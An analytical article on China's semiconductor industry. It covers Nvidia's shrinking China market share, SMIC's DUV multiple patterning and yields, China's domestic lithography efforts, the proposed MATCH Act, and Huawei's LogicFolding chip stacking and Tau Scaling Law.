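Nvidia says it once had about 95 percent of the Chinese market, and the market research firm IDC has tracked its decline. The figures for 2025 come from The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*, and those for the first half of 2026 from TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Both articles relay IDC reports that Reuters had seen. The Chinese companies' 2025 shares in the table are calculated from the number of chips they shipped.

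| Supplier | Share in 2025 | Share in first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 55% | 34% |
| Huawei | about 20% | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | about 7% | 7% |
| Cambricon | about 3% | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | about 3% | 4% |

Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, down 44 percent from a year earlier, a drop of roughly 530,000. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from more than 300,000, so it gained at most about 270,000. Even if every extra Huawei chip replaced an Nvidia chip, Huawei offset only about half of Nvidia's loss. Other Chinese suppliers covered some of the rest, since nine of the 11 that IDC tracks shipped more than they had a year earlier.

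The whole market came to about 2 million chips in those six months, compared with about 4 million in all of 2025. Chinese suppliers' share was growing, but if IDC counted the same way both times, China was buying AI chips no faster in early 2026 than it had on average in 2025, while Nvidia's worldwide data-centre business was doubling. These counts don't adjust for how powerful each chip is, so Nvidia's share of the computing power that China bought was probably higher than 34 percent.

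Other estimates vary widely. The brokerage Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had roughly 40 percent of the market in 2025, and predicted that Nvidia's share would fall to 8 percent in 2026 while Huawei's rose to 50 percent, according to the Associated Press story *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (ABC News, 2026). Xu said in the autumn that Nvidia's share was hard to measure, but that, on the figures Huawei could collect, Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia. IDC still ranked Nvidia ahead, at least until June.

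Nvidia's Jensen Huang gives a lower number than any of them: "In China, we have now dropped to zero." He said this in an interview that *Nvidia Has Zero Market Share In China After Export Controls* (Ranasinghe, 2026) says was released on 30 April 2026. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also said that Nvidia had not yet sent any H200s to China.

The two figures for Nvidia's share, 34 percent and zero, could both be right if they measure different things. Huang was probably talking about what Nvidia now sells to Chinese data centres with both governments' permission. IDC estimates how many chips reach the Chinese market, which could include older stock and chips that came through middlemen or smugglers. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) reports that IDC did not say which products make up the 34 percent, or whether it had counted the B200 and B300. The United States has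 not allowed the sale of those two chips, which are among Nvidia's most powerful, to China, so if IDC counted them, some of Nvidia's remaining share is contraband.

Even at an assumed price of only $5,000 each, the 678,000 chips IDC estimated would be worth $3.4 billion, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia expecting no such revenue from China. IDC may have overestimated, or many chips may be reaching China by routes that don't appear in Nvidia's accounts as sales to China.

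Huang also has a reason to prefer the lower number, because a share of zero supports his criticism of American policy better than 34 percent does. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China* reports his argument that giving up the whole Chinese market was a mistake and that the policy "has already largely backfired". He has repeatedly accused Washington of handing a $50 billion market to Huawei. That accusation leaves out China's role, since TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia’s China market share fallen to zero* attributes the collapse to a Chinese ban on Nvidia's chips as well as to American controls.

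### Sales of Chinese chipmaking machines

Toolmakers are a better test of Xu's claim than AI chip designers, because he was thanking the United States for the growth of an entire supply chain. According to its annual reports, Naura, China's largest maker of chipmaking machines, increased its revenue from 4.1 billion yuan in 2019 to 29.8 billion in 2024. AMEC's rose from 1.9 billion to 9.1 billion. Naura's revenue grew by about 49 percent a year over those five years, up from about 35 percent a year between 2017 and 2019, even though fast growth is much harder to sustain as a company gets bigger. The acceleration fits Xu's account, but Naura was already growing quickly before the United States pushed Chinese chipmakers to buy from local suppliers.

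Estimates of the Chinese-made share of equipment in Chinese factories are less reliable. In January 2026 the research firm TrendForce relayed an estimate of about 35 percent for 2025, up from 25 percent in 2024. The share varies widely by type of machine. Chinese companies compete seriously in etching and cleaning, but they supply almost none of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns. A factory can therefore replace many of its American machines and still depend on a Dutch one for lithography, the step that limits what it can make.

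The boom in AI has also helped companies that owe little to American restrictions. Global Times' *Chinese chip firms release strong profit forecasts for 2025* reports that JHT, which makes machines for testing finished chips, expected its 2025 profit to rise by 104 to 168 percent. JHT attributed this to strong demand for packaging and testing equipment and to its own research. Montage, which designs chips that connect memory to processors, credited the AI trend. But Ma Jihua, an industry observer quoted by the state newspaper, mentioned the room that American restrictions had opened up in the market, along with demand and government support.

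Rising sales don't always make toolmakers stronger, either. NewMaxx's May 2026 headline reports record revenue for the toolmakers but falling profit margins. Companies may be cutting prices to win trial orders or competing harder with each other, which would help the factories that buy the machines. But lower margins leave less money for research from each sale, and the argument depends on sales paying for research.

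### What the buyers lose

This growth has a downside for Chinese customers, who are accepting products that many of them would not otherwise choose. According to 界面新闻, Xu said in the autumn that customers buy Ascend because they have geopolitics in mind and want more than one supplier, even though Ascend still lags behind its competitors. Those are good reasons to buy some Ascend chips as insurance, but weaker reasons to use them for everything.

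Customers with a choice often still prefer Nvidia. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese suppliers had passed half of the overall market by July, but Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced AI models. Smugglers take legal risks to bring Nvidia chips into China, which suggests that buyers are not content with the domestic ones.

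Other companies rented Nvidia's chips in South-East Asian data centres until the American rule of November 2026 restricted this. In a commentary on ifeng that month, the business writer 毕亚军 (Bi Yajun) welcomed the rule as a push for Huawei, but conceded that companies training their models abroad would have to change chips and adapt their software. Bi also thought that without the blockade Huawei itself might still be using Nvidia's chips. He meant this as praise for what pressure can achieve, but it also suggests that buyers would choose Nvidia if they could.

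China's AI companies lose time adapting software to Ascend, but this work also improves Ascend. An engineer who spends months getting a model to run on it is in effect doing some of Huawei's testing. At the same press meeting as Xu, Liao Heng, the chief scientist of HiSilicon, said that Ascend's first obstacle had been software more than hardware. Researchers had grown up with CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and had found Ascend hard to use as recently as two years before. Liao said the gap had since narrowed a great deal, partly because new programming languages had made CUDA less important and partly because Huawei had learned from its earlier chips.

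Whether that is worth it for China depends on whether the suppliers eventually become good enough to win customers without help. Protection gives them time to learn, but it also removes customers' most effective threat, buying from somebody else. With nine out of 11 suppliers growing at once in a market with too few chips, it is difficult to tell which would survive if Nvidia came back. Chinese companies still put some pressure on each other, but none sets as high a standard as Nvidia.

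More demand also stops helping once the factories are full. Xu said that supply limits Ascend's sales. Huawei delivers as many chips as it can get made, but this falls far short of what Chinese customers want, and it exports very few. Xu expected supply and demand for AI equipment to balance worldwide in about 2029, and somewhat later in China. While supply is short, turning away another Nvidia shipment at customs lengthens the queue for Ascend chips without increasing their production. Huawei would learn faster only if SMIC and the other factories could make more chips, which they have to do without the best machines.

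## Making advanced chips without the best machines

China cannot buy the lithography machines that print the finest lines. A lithography machine takes the pattern for each layer of a chip from a plate called a mask. Lenses or mirrors shrink the image and project it onto a wafer coated with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. The factory can then wash away part of the photoresist before etching.

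Light spreads as it travels, so lines that are too close together blur into one. A short formula gives the limit:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next, and half of it is roughly the width of a line. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as mask design and resist quality. Good engineering lowers k1, but not below 0.25 in a single exposure.

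The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. A film of water between the lens and the wafer raises their numerical aperture to 1.35 and gives these "immersion" machines their name. With a k1 of 0.28, which is close to the floor, the result is:

0.28 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 40 nm

An EUV machine uses light of 13.5 nm and has a smaller aperture, 0.33. Even with a much less demanding k1 of 0.4, it does far better:

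0.4 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 ≈ 16 nm

In one exposure, an immersion machine can print lines at a pitch of about 80 nm, and an EUV machine at about 33 nm. These are real distances, unlike the names of nodes.

### Getting finer lines out of the same light

A factory without EUV gets past the 80 nm limit by multiple patterning, which means making the lines of one layer in several rounds. One common method works like this:

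1. The DUV machine prints lines in a temporary material at a pitch of 80 nm.
2. Another machine covers them with a thin, even film, which also coats their sides.
3. An etching machine removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it standing on both sides of each line.
4. The factory dissolves the original lines. Two thin walls now stand where each line was, at a pitch of 40 nm, and serve as a stencil for etching.

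Engineers call this self-aligned double patterning. Repeating steps 2 to 4 on the new walls halves the pitch again, to 20 nm, and the process is then called quadruple patterning.

SMIC uses both double and quadruple patterning. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) examines cross-sections of a Huawei phone processor made on N+3, SMIC's newest process. The chip's finest wires have a pitch of 32.5 nm. To make them with double patterning, SMIC would have had to print lines 65 nm apart, which an immersion machine can't do. SMIC therefore probably used quadruple patterning, which starts with lines 130 nm apart that the machine can print easily. The next two layers, at 38 and 40 nm, are about as fine as double patterning allows. Several layers above those have a pitch of 80 to 82 nm, the limit for a single exposure. An EUV machine could have printed even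 the finest of these layers in roughly one exposure.

According to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, TSMC made its first 7 nm chips with immersion DUV machines in 2018 and was using EUV for 5 nm chips by 2020. SMIC therefore didn't have to invent the DUV method, but it has had to push it further. Huawei has also worked on the method and has filed patents on quadruple patterning, according to Fortune.

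Each extra round takes time because the wafer has to go back through machines for coating, etching, cleaning and inspection. The walls also form closed loops around the ends of the original lines, so the factory needs further exposures to cut the loops apart. A factory with the same machines therefore finishes fewer wafers a month.

Each additional exposure must also line up with the earlier ones. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* gives an alignment error of 2.5 nm for ASML's current flagship immersion machines. If a layer needs three exposures and their errors are independent, the typical combined error is 2.5 × √3, or about 4.3 nm. That is a quarter of the half-pitch of SMIC's finest wires. Many of the machines in Chinese factories are older and less accurate.

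Finally, every step can ruin chips by leaving a particle or a scratch. If multiple patterning adds 30 steps and each leaves 99.5 percent of the chips intact, only about 86 percent survive all 30.

### Why large chips suffer most

Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, depends on how many defects there are and how large each chip is. In the simplest model, defects fall on the wafer at random and one is enough to ruin a chip:

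Y = exp(−area × defect density)

For a large AI chip of 6 cm², a density of 0.1 defects per cm² gives a yield of exp(−0.6), or about 55 percent. At 0.3 defects per cm² the yield is exp(−1.8), about 17 percent. Smaller chips lose much less:

| Chip area | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.3 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 cm² (Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor) | 87% | 66% |
| 4 cm² (one of two processor dies in an Ascend 950) | 67% | 30% |
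| 6 cm² | 55% | 17% |

These defect densities are illustrative, not measured at SMIC, but they show why a foundry with an immature process can sell phone chips long before it can make AI chips at a reasonable cost. Yield is probably also why Huawei chose smaller dies (pieces of silicon) for its 2026 AI chip. According to Epoch AI, the 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, used two dies of about 6.65 cm² each. The newer Ascend 950 uses two of about 4 cm² each.

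SMIC doesn't publish its yields. LaPedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* gives the most detailed outside estimates, which date from before N+3 chips went on sale. Sam Wang, a consultant, modelled a Huawei phone processor and two Huawei AI chips of different sizes, and estimated yields of 25 to 46 percent on SMIC's 7 nm-class process and 15 to 36 percent on a 5 nm-class one. An analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen believed that SMIC's next process was still on a pilot line, with yields below 20 percent.

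Wang's numbers don't fit the simple formula. If a phone chip of 1.4 cm² yields 46 percent, the defect density is about 0.55 per cm², and a 6 cm² chip should then yield under 4 percent, not 25. Real yields can be higher than the formula predicts because defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips untouched, and because a designer can switch off a faulty part of an AI chip and sell the rest. The estimates still depend heavily on assumptions. SMIC has been selling N+3 chips in quantity, so its yields have probably improved since, but nobody outside the company has shown by how much.

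In March, TechInsights judged in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that N+3 was not viable for large AI chips because yields would be too low. But Epoch AI believes that SMIC makes the Ascend 950 on N+3. Both could be right, because Huawei has no better supplier and may accept yields that a company able to order from TSMC would not.

### How many wafers SMIC can process

Estimates of volume disagree by more than a factor of two. The research firm SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity for chips of 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this estimate conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing Nikkei, reported in February that all of China produced fewer than 20,000 such wafers, presumably per month, and wanted to reach 100,000 within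 one or two years. A factory can finish far fewer wafers than its capacity, but the gap is so wide that the two sources are probably also counting different production lines.

Yield matters as much as the number of wafers. A 300 mm wafer holds about 140 Ascend 950 dies. With 0.3 defects per cm², about 43 work, enough for 21 finished chips. At that yield, 20,000 wafers a month would supply about 5 million Ascend 950s a year, more than three times the 1.5 million Ascend chips of all types that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. With 0.55 defects per cm², the same wafers would supply fewer than 2 million, and phone chips need wafers too. So SMIC could be causing the Ascend shortage that Xu described only if its yields are still poor. Epoch AI considers memory the tighter limit.

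SMIC is also no longer the only important manufacturer. Ahmad and Wagner report that it is licensing its two latest processes to its rival Hua Hong on the government's orders. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei is building its own factories.

### What outside laboratories found in Huawei's chips

Huawei rarely reveals who made a chip or how, so most of the reliable evidence comes from firms that buy its products and cut them open. The best known, TechInsights, examined the Kirin 9000S, the processor in Huawei's 2023 Mate 60 Pro, and found that SMIC had made it on a 7 nm process using only DUV machines, according to The Next Web's *Huawei’s ‘chip queen’ returns from seven years in the shadows*. Huawei's last flagship processor from TSMC was a 5 nm chip, so three years after losing TSMC, Huawei was back in the market with a chip made on a process one generation older.

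In 2025 rumours spread that the Kirin X90, the processor in Huawei's folding laptop, was a 5 nm chip. TechInsights examined it and found that it was made with N+2, the same 7 nm process that SMIC had used in 2023.

The next real step came at the end of that year with the Kirin 9030, used in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified a new process, N+3, which packs transistors more tightly than N+2 but is still well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. TechInsights later reconstructed, layer by layer, how SMIC had made the chip, and repeated that conclusion in *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*.

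Ahmad and Wagner of SemiAnalysis took the same processor apart in 2026 and found that N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's N6, an improved version of its 7 nm process, fits about 108 million. SMIC achieved this density partly through cleverer layout, for example by placing electrical contacts directly above the transistors' gates instead of beside them. SemiAnalysis used the article to advertise its new laboratory as a competitor to TechInsights, which makes the two firms' agreement that N+3 belongs to the 7 nm family somewhat more convincing.

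Intel's process can fit far more transistors into the same area than SMIC's, although SMIC's finest wires are closer together than those in Intel's latest laptop processors, at 32.5 nm against 36 nm. The wire spacing gives a misleading answer to the question in Ahmad and Wagner's title because it describes a single layer of short wires, and Ahmad and Wagner themselves call the comparison cherry-picked.

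Performance lags further behind than density. The fastest core in the Kirin 9030 draws 4.5 watts. Apple's low-power core, which iPhones use for light work, delivers 20 percent more performance on 1 watt, making it more than five times as efficient. The difference is due partly to the manufacturing process and partly to Huawei's core designs, which Ahmad and Wagner place a few generations behind the best. They rate the whole chip as similar to those in top Android phones of three years earlier.

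The 12 GB version they opened had only Samsung memory chips, while 16 GB versions had chips from either Samsung or the Chinese maker CXMT.

Teardowns of AI chips give weaker evidence of SMIC's progress. Epoch AI cites one that found processor dies from TSMC in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025. Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled large numbers of foreign parts. Some of the growth in Ascend sales up to 2025 therefore came from Taiwanese factories rather than from China's own supply chain, whose growth Xu was thanking the United States for.

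### The gap to TSMC

TSMC now makes 2 nm chips. Nvidia's newest AI chips use a slightly older process, N3P, with about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, twice as many as N+3. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead until 2030, because both foundries will go on improving. Fortune reported in May that the gap was about five years, which is a fair summary for phone chips.

The lag may get longer. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that SMIC's next process, N+4, could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, about as dense as TSMC's 5 nm process. They think no single step is impossible, but several more layers would need quadruple patterning, so they expect N+4 to be harder and more expensive than N+3. Epoch AI thinks Huawei will probably first use N+4 in an AI chip in late 2028. TSMC has been making 5 nm chips since 2020, so Huawei's AI chips would then be eight years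 behind in density, though its phone chips might reach that density sooner.

Huawei's planned way around this is LogicFolding, which adds transistors by stacking layers of silicon and so relies less on finer printing.

### How far China's own lithography machines have come

News reports often treat a machine on sale, a machine on trial and a laboratory experiment as the same kind of breakthrough. At the end of 2026 the main Chinese projects are at very different stages:

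| Type of machine | Who is behind it | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography for packaging | AMIES, spun out of SMEE | In commercial use |
| Dry DUV for 90 nm chips | SMEE | On offer for years, few buyers |
| Immersion DUV for 28 nm chips | Aishengna | First units, for testing in factories |
| EUV | State project coordinated by Huawei | Prototype that makes light but no chips |

SMEE, a state-backed company in Shanghai, has worked on DUV machines since 2002. Tom's Hardware says its 90 nm machine is in mass production, but AI Futures Project says sales have been negligible. Both can be true if SMEE can build the machine but factories don't want it. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no manufacturer had dared to switch on a domestic lithography machine in its factory.

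Immersion machines matter more because advanced chips depend on them. Reuters reported in July 2026 that Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology, a state-owned company founded in 2023, had begun making them. The report, carried by the Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), describes a plan for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. Reuters' source called this mass production, but said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

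The "28 nm" in the machine's description is again a node name. With multiple patterning, the machine could reportedly reach 7 nm, but by August nobody had shown it in public or disclosed its speed and accuracy. Many of its critical parts come from Japan, and late deliveries of them are limiting production to about five machines this year. That is under 4 percent of the roughly 130 immersion machines that ASML supplies in a typical year, according to Tom's Hardware. Future export controls could stop the Japanese parts altogether.

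The EUV project is much further from factory use. TrendForce (2025), citing a Reuters investigation, describes a prototype that engineers completed in early 2025 using parts from older ASML machines. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips is 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. One obstacle is the power of the light. A research group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts, according to Tom's Hardware, while ASML's production machines deliver about 600.

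China is also rumoured to have a real EUV machine already. In 2026 US officials asked ASML whether one had reached the country, and told reporters that ASML had shipped EUV-related equipment there. TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) reports ASML's reply that it can account for all 314 machines in use and 26 retired ones, none of them in China. The officials offered no proof that China has a machine, and a stolen one would be hard to keep running because EUV machines need constant maintenance by ASML's engineers.

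Forecasts for the Chinese machines differ by years. Analysts at the bank UBS expect China to produce immersion DUV machines in volume within two to five years but no EUV machines within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). They compare China's abilities today to ASML's in about 2004.

AI Futures Project, writing before the news about Aishengna, was more pessimistic. It matched each Chinese prototype to the most similar ASML machine, then added the years ASML and its customers had needed to advance from that machine. The best Chinese immersion machine of 2025 resembled ASML's of 2007. ASML built a machine suited to 7 nm chips eight years after that, and TSMC was making such chips in volume after 11 years, so the estimate for China is 2033 to 2036. The same method gives 2037 to 2039 for EUV.

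Much of the disagreement about DUV comes from different definitions of success. UBS is predicting when China can build the machines in quantity, while AI Futures Project is predicting when factories will use them to make 7 nm chips on a large scale, which is harder and will come later. China could develop the machines faster than ASML did, since it knows which designs worked, has hired former ASML engineers and doesn't need the project to make a profit. But its suppliers are weaker and its customers less experienced than ASML's were. Aishengna's first machines are a reason to move the DUV forecast somewhat earlier, but results from production wafers would be a much stronger reason.

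The history of these companies gives Xu's claim some support. SMEE had state money for two decades but never got an immersion machine into regular production. Huawei began helping Chinese toolmakers after it lost access to TSMC in 2020, according to AI Futures Project. Yuliangsheng, a company linked to Huawei and founded in 2022, had a prototype on trial at SMIC by September 2025. Aishengna has since absorbed the teams from both Yuliangsheng and SMEE.

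### What SMIC still needs from abroad

SMIC still prints its advanced chips on foreign machines. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, attributes China's 7 nm chips to DUV machines that ASML delivered before the restrictions took effect. Tom's Hardware says China makes all its advanced chips, including the Kirin 9030, on ASML's machines. Foreign photoresist is nearly as hard to replace. According to AI Futures Project, Chinese producers supply less than 1 percent of the types that DUV machines use.

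Chinese factories bought many DUV machines while they could. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), they spent more than $13 billion on them between 2024 and early 2026, and over 300 are now running in China. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion.

But stockpiled lithography machines still need spare parts, software updates and regular adjustment, most of which only ASML can provide. Shilov reported in *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* that suppliers' reluctance to service advanced machines in China was already causing more breakdowns and defective chips in 2024.

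The MATCH Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, targets this weakness. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If they refused, the United States could apply its own rules to foreign machines that contain American technology. ASML would have to stop selling immersion machines to the leading Chinese chipmakers and stop servicing the ones they already have.

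The Dutch government has rejected the bill as an intrusion on its sovereignty and fears it would speed up China's efforts to build its own machines. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says that without ASML's maintenance, yields in Chinese factories would decline within 12 to 18 months, though it gives no source for that estimate. The factories are already preparing by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the grey market. Critics of the bill expect the factories to take some machines apart and copy them.

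A servicing ban would give Aishengna eager customers, as earlier restrictions did for other Chinese toolmakers, but Aishengna could not build enough machines for them in time. Even if it built the 20 it plans for 2027 and kept up that rate, it would need 15 years to replace the 300 machines from ASML.

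## LogicFolding, the design Xu was asked about

LogicFolding arranges transistors on two levels instead of one to shorten the distances between them. Designers can do this even though SMIC struggles to make transistors smaller without EUV machines. According to Tom's Hardware, Xu was discussing LogicFolding when he thanked the United States.

He Tingbo's talk of 25 May was a keynote at the IEEE International Symposium on Circuits and Systems (ISCAS) in Shanghai. That morning she also posted a paper, *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026), on ChinaXiv, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' server for research not yet peer reviewed. A second version followed on 3 July, and the journal *Science China Information Sciences* published the paper in August.

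### Why wires limit chips

A signal travels down a wire by charging it up, and this takes time. Engineers describe the delay with a time constant, written with the Greek letter τ (tau):

τ = R × C

R is the wire's resistance, and C is its capacitance, the charge it needs to reach a given voltage. After one τ, the wire has reached about 63 percent of its final voltage. A wire with a resistance of 1,000 ohms and a capacitance of 100 femtofarads has a τ of 100 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), almost a third of one clock cycle in a 3.1 GHz processor. Doubling the wire's length doubles both its resistance and its capacitance, so its τ rises to 400 picoseconds, longer than the whole cycle.

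Shrinking a chip's components speeds up its transistors but not its wires. *Lattice QCD and the Computational Frontier* (2022), a paper on computers for particle physics, derives that if a wire's length and thickness shrink by the same factor, the higher resistance of the thinner metal cancels out the benefit of the shorter length. A wire that still has to cross the whole chip gets thinner without getting shorter, so its delay increases.

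Huawei says wires and communication now cause more than 70 percent of the delay in a one-megabit block of SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor (Silicon Semiconductor, *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post-Moore semiconductor era*, 2026). Designers can divide a long wire with repeaters, small amplifiers that refresh the signal. Delay then grows in proportion to the wire's length instead of the square of its length, but the repeaters take up space and use power.

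### What the Tau Scaling Law states

He Tingbo argues that smaller transistors were only ever a means of saving time. Her paper extends τ from single wires to whole computers and gives each level its own time constant:

τ = f(τ_transistor, τ_circuit, τ_chip, τ_system)

For a transistor, τ is the time it takes to switch. For a circuit it is the delay along the wires, for a chip the time to calculate and fetch data from memory, and for a system the time that messages take between chips. The law itself is a rule for going from one generation to the next:

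τ(n+1) = τ(n) / α

The paper gives α as about 1.3 a year for phones, 1.5 for self-driving systems and up to 10 for AI. At 1.3 a year, delay would halve in just over two and a half years.

The paper doesn't define the function f, so nobody can use it to calculate a system's total τ from its parts. The values of α come from Huawei's experience, not from physics. Clock speed alone won't deliver the 30 percent figure for phones. On Huawei's roadmap, the fastest core in its phone chips goes from 3.1 GHz in 2026 to 4 GHz in 2029, or about 9 percent a year. The rest would have to come from other sources, such as faster memory or more parallel processing.

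Yang Xuezhi, a former Huawei engineer, called the work good engineering but not a law. That seems right. Moore's Law, though also not a law of physics, gave the whole industry one rate, which outsiders could check by counting transistors. A rule whose rate ranges from 1.3 to 10 depending on the product is closer to a design goal. But Zhou Jianjun, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, told Science and Technology Daily (2026) that the breakthrough was "reconstructing the semiconductor industry's 50-year evolution path".

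In a press release on the day of the talk, Huawei (2026) said that over six years it had designed and mass-produced 381 chips based on the law. That is more than one new chip a week, which shows how much design work Huawei kept up under the restrictions. But the count ends in May 2026, months before the first chip with LogicFolding went on sale, so it doesn't show whether folding works. Huawei also announced the law only after it had made the chips.

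### Folding a chip in two

Wires on a chip run at right angles, so on a flat chip 2 units long and 1 unit wide, the route from one corner to the opposite one is 2 + 1 = 3 units long. Cutting the chip across the middle and stacking one half on the other gives two layers, each 1 unit by 1 unit. The longest route is then 1 + 1 = 2 units, plus a vertical connection too short to matter.

If the wire has repeaters, its delay falls in line with its length, by a third. Without repeaters the delay depends on length squared:

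(2/3)² = 4/9

It therefore falls by about 56 percent. This is an illustration, not a measurement of any Huawei chip. Most signals never cross a whole chip, and the transistors along the way add delay that folding doesn't reduce.

Huawei's measured savings vary widely. *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026), a second paper posted in September, reports that wires on folded routes became 20 percent shorter in typical processor cores and up to 70 percent shorter on some critical paths. Critical paths are the slowest routes between points where the chip stores results, and the slowest one sets the clock speed. Folding also simplified the network that distributes the clock signal. In one block, the network's wiring became 28 percent shorter and the number of amplifiers fell from 43,600 to 19,000.

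Yu Chengdong, who runs Huawei's consumer business, said in October that delay on critical paths had fallen by more than 30 percent, 观察者网 reports. The chip's top clock speed rose by only 12.7 percent, according to 凤凰网科技's *华为详解麒麟9050系列* (2026). If every critical path took 30 percent less time, the clock could run more than 40 percent faster. The gain was probably smaller because Huawei folded only some of the paths, as He Tingbo's paper confirms, and used part of the time it saved to run the chip at a lower voltage.

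### How two layers become one circuit

In ordinary stacking, a packaging firm joins finished chips, often with tiny balls of solder. Each chip is a complete unit, and signals pass between chips at a limited number of points. With LogicFolding, engineers plan one circuit across two layers. A signal can begin in the upper layer, pass through the lower one and return within a single clock cycle.

This needs far more connections than solder can provide, so Huawei uses hybrid bonding, which He Tingbo compares to welding:

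1. The factory makes two wafers, each with copper pads set into an insulating surface.
2. It aligns them face to face and presses them together.
3. It heats them slowly. The insulating surfaces bond into one layer, and the copper pads expand until they fuse.

The important measure is the pitch, the distance from one pad to the next. It is about 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) in some of the most advanced chips from other companies, and Huawei has reached 1.5 micrometres. A fine pitch matters because the uppermost wires on each layer are only 0.72 micrometres apart. If the pads are much farther apart than that, signals must detour sideways to reach one, which adds back the wire that folding was supposed to remove. He Tingbo's rule of thumb is that the pad pitch should be less than three times the wire pitch, and Huawei's is about twice the wire pitch.

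Huawei says its first folded chip has more than 50 million bonds. The figure is plausible because each layer measures about 1.2 cm², enough for about 54 million pads at that pitch. Only 10 to 15 percent of the bonds carry signals, and the rest presumably supply power or serve as spares.

Each vertical link also has some resistance and capacitance. Folding a route makes sense only if the shorter wires save more time than the link adds. According to the paper, this is so far true for memory and for critical paths in phones.

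He Tingbo writes that Huawei reached the 1.5-micrometre pitch on 40 nm tooling, several generations older than the tooling SMIC needs for its best transistors. LogicFolding thus moves some of the difficulty from lithography, where China is weakest, to bonding, polishing and alignment. The first paper describes years of joint development with foundry, equipment and software partners, which fits Xu's claim that a whole supply chain had grown. But it doesn't name the partners or say how many are Chinese.

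### What the density and efficiency figures mean

The chip that the papers call Kirin 2026 went on sale as the Kirin 9050 Pro. Huawei says it has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, 53.5 percent more than the 155 million in the Kirin 9030 Pro of 2025. Previously, it had taken three years of shrinking transistors to achieve about the same gain.

These figures aren't comparable with the densities that outside laboratories publish, such as SemiAnalysis's 113 million for the Kirin 9030. The difference comes from the method. Huawei divides 2 by the area of a small repeating unit of the layout, the distance between transistor gates multiplied by the height of a standard cell. 虎嗅网's *SemiAnalysis公开麒麟9030拆解报告* (2026), a summary of the SemiAnalysis teardown, gives these as 57 and 228 nm:

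2 / (57 nm × 228 nm) ≈ 154 million per square millimetre

This is almost exactly Huawei's figure for the old chip. SemiAnalysis uses the industry's usual method, which gives a lower result. If the same ratio applies to the new chip, its 238 million would be about 174 million by the usual method. TSMC's N3P process fits about 224 million into a single layer.

The 238 million figure also appears to count the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. Counting the area of both, since SMIC has to make both, would give a density of about 119 million by Huawei's method, lower than the flat chip's. Folding lets the chip take up less space in a phone without reducing the amount of silicon needed.

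Huawei has also described its energy figure in two ways. The first version of the paper claims a 41 percent gain in power efficiency for the processor's fastest core. In the English abstract of the July version, He Tingbo changed this to 41 percent less power at equal performance. The second claim is much stronger, because a core that does the same work with 59 percent of the power is about 69 percent more efficient. Her September paper supports the stronger claim, but only on one benchmark made from pieces of common phone apps. In November Huawei was again advertising a 41 percent gain in efficiency.

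Huawei's best-known target is for 2031, when it expects its high-end chips to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process. The first paper gives this density as more than 400 million transistors per square millimetre, though another passage gives the period as up to 2035. According to 虎嗅网, today's high-end stacked chips already exceed the 2031 target if everyone uses the same counting method.

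Huawei could match the density of a 1.4 nm process by stacking three or four layers of older transistors, but each transistor would still switch more slowly or use more power than one from a real 1.4 nm process. SMIC would also have to make every layer, so the cost per transistor might not fall.

### Inside the Kirin 9050 Pro

Huawei launched the chip on 7 September in the Mate XT 2, a phone that folds in three. It was Huawei's first new Kirin chip at a flagship launch in six years, according to Xinhua's *Huawei unveils high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026). Two groups had opened the chip within a month.

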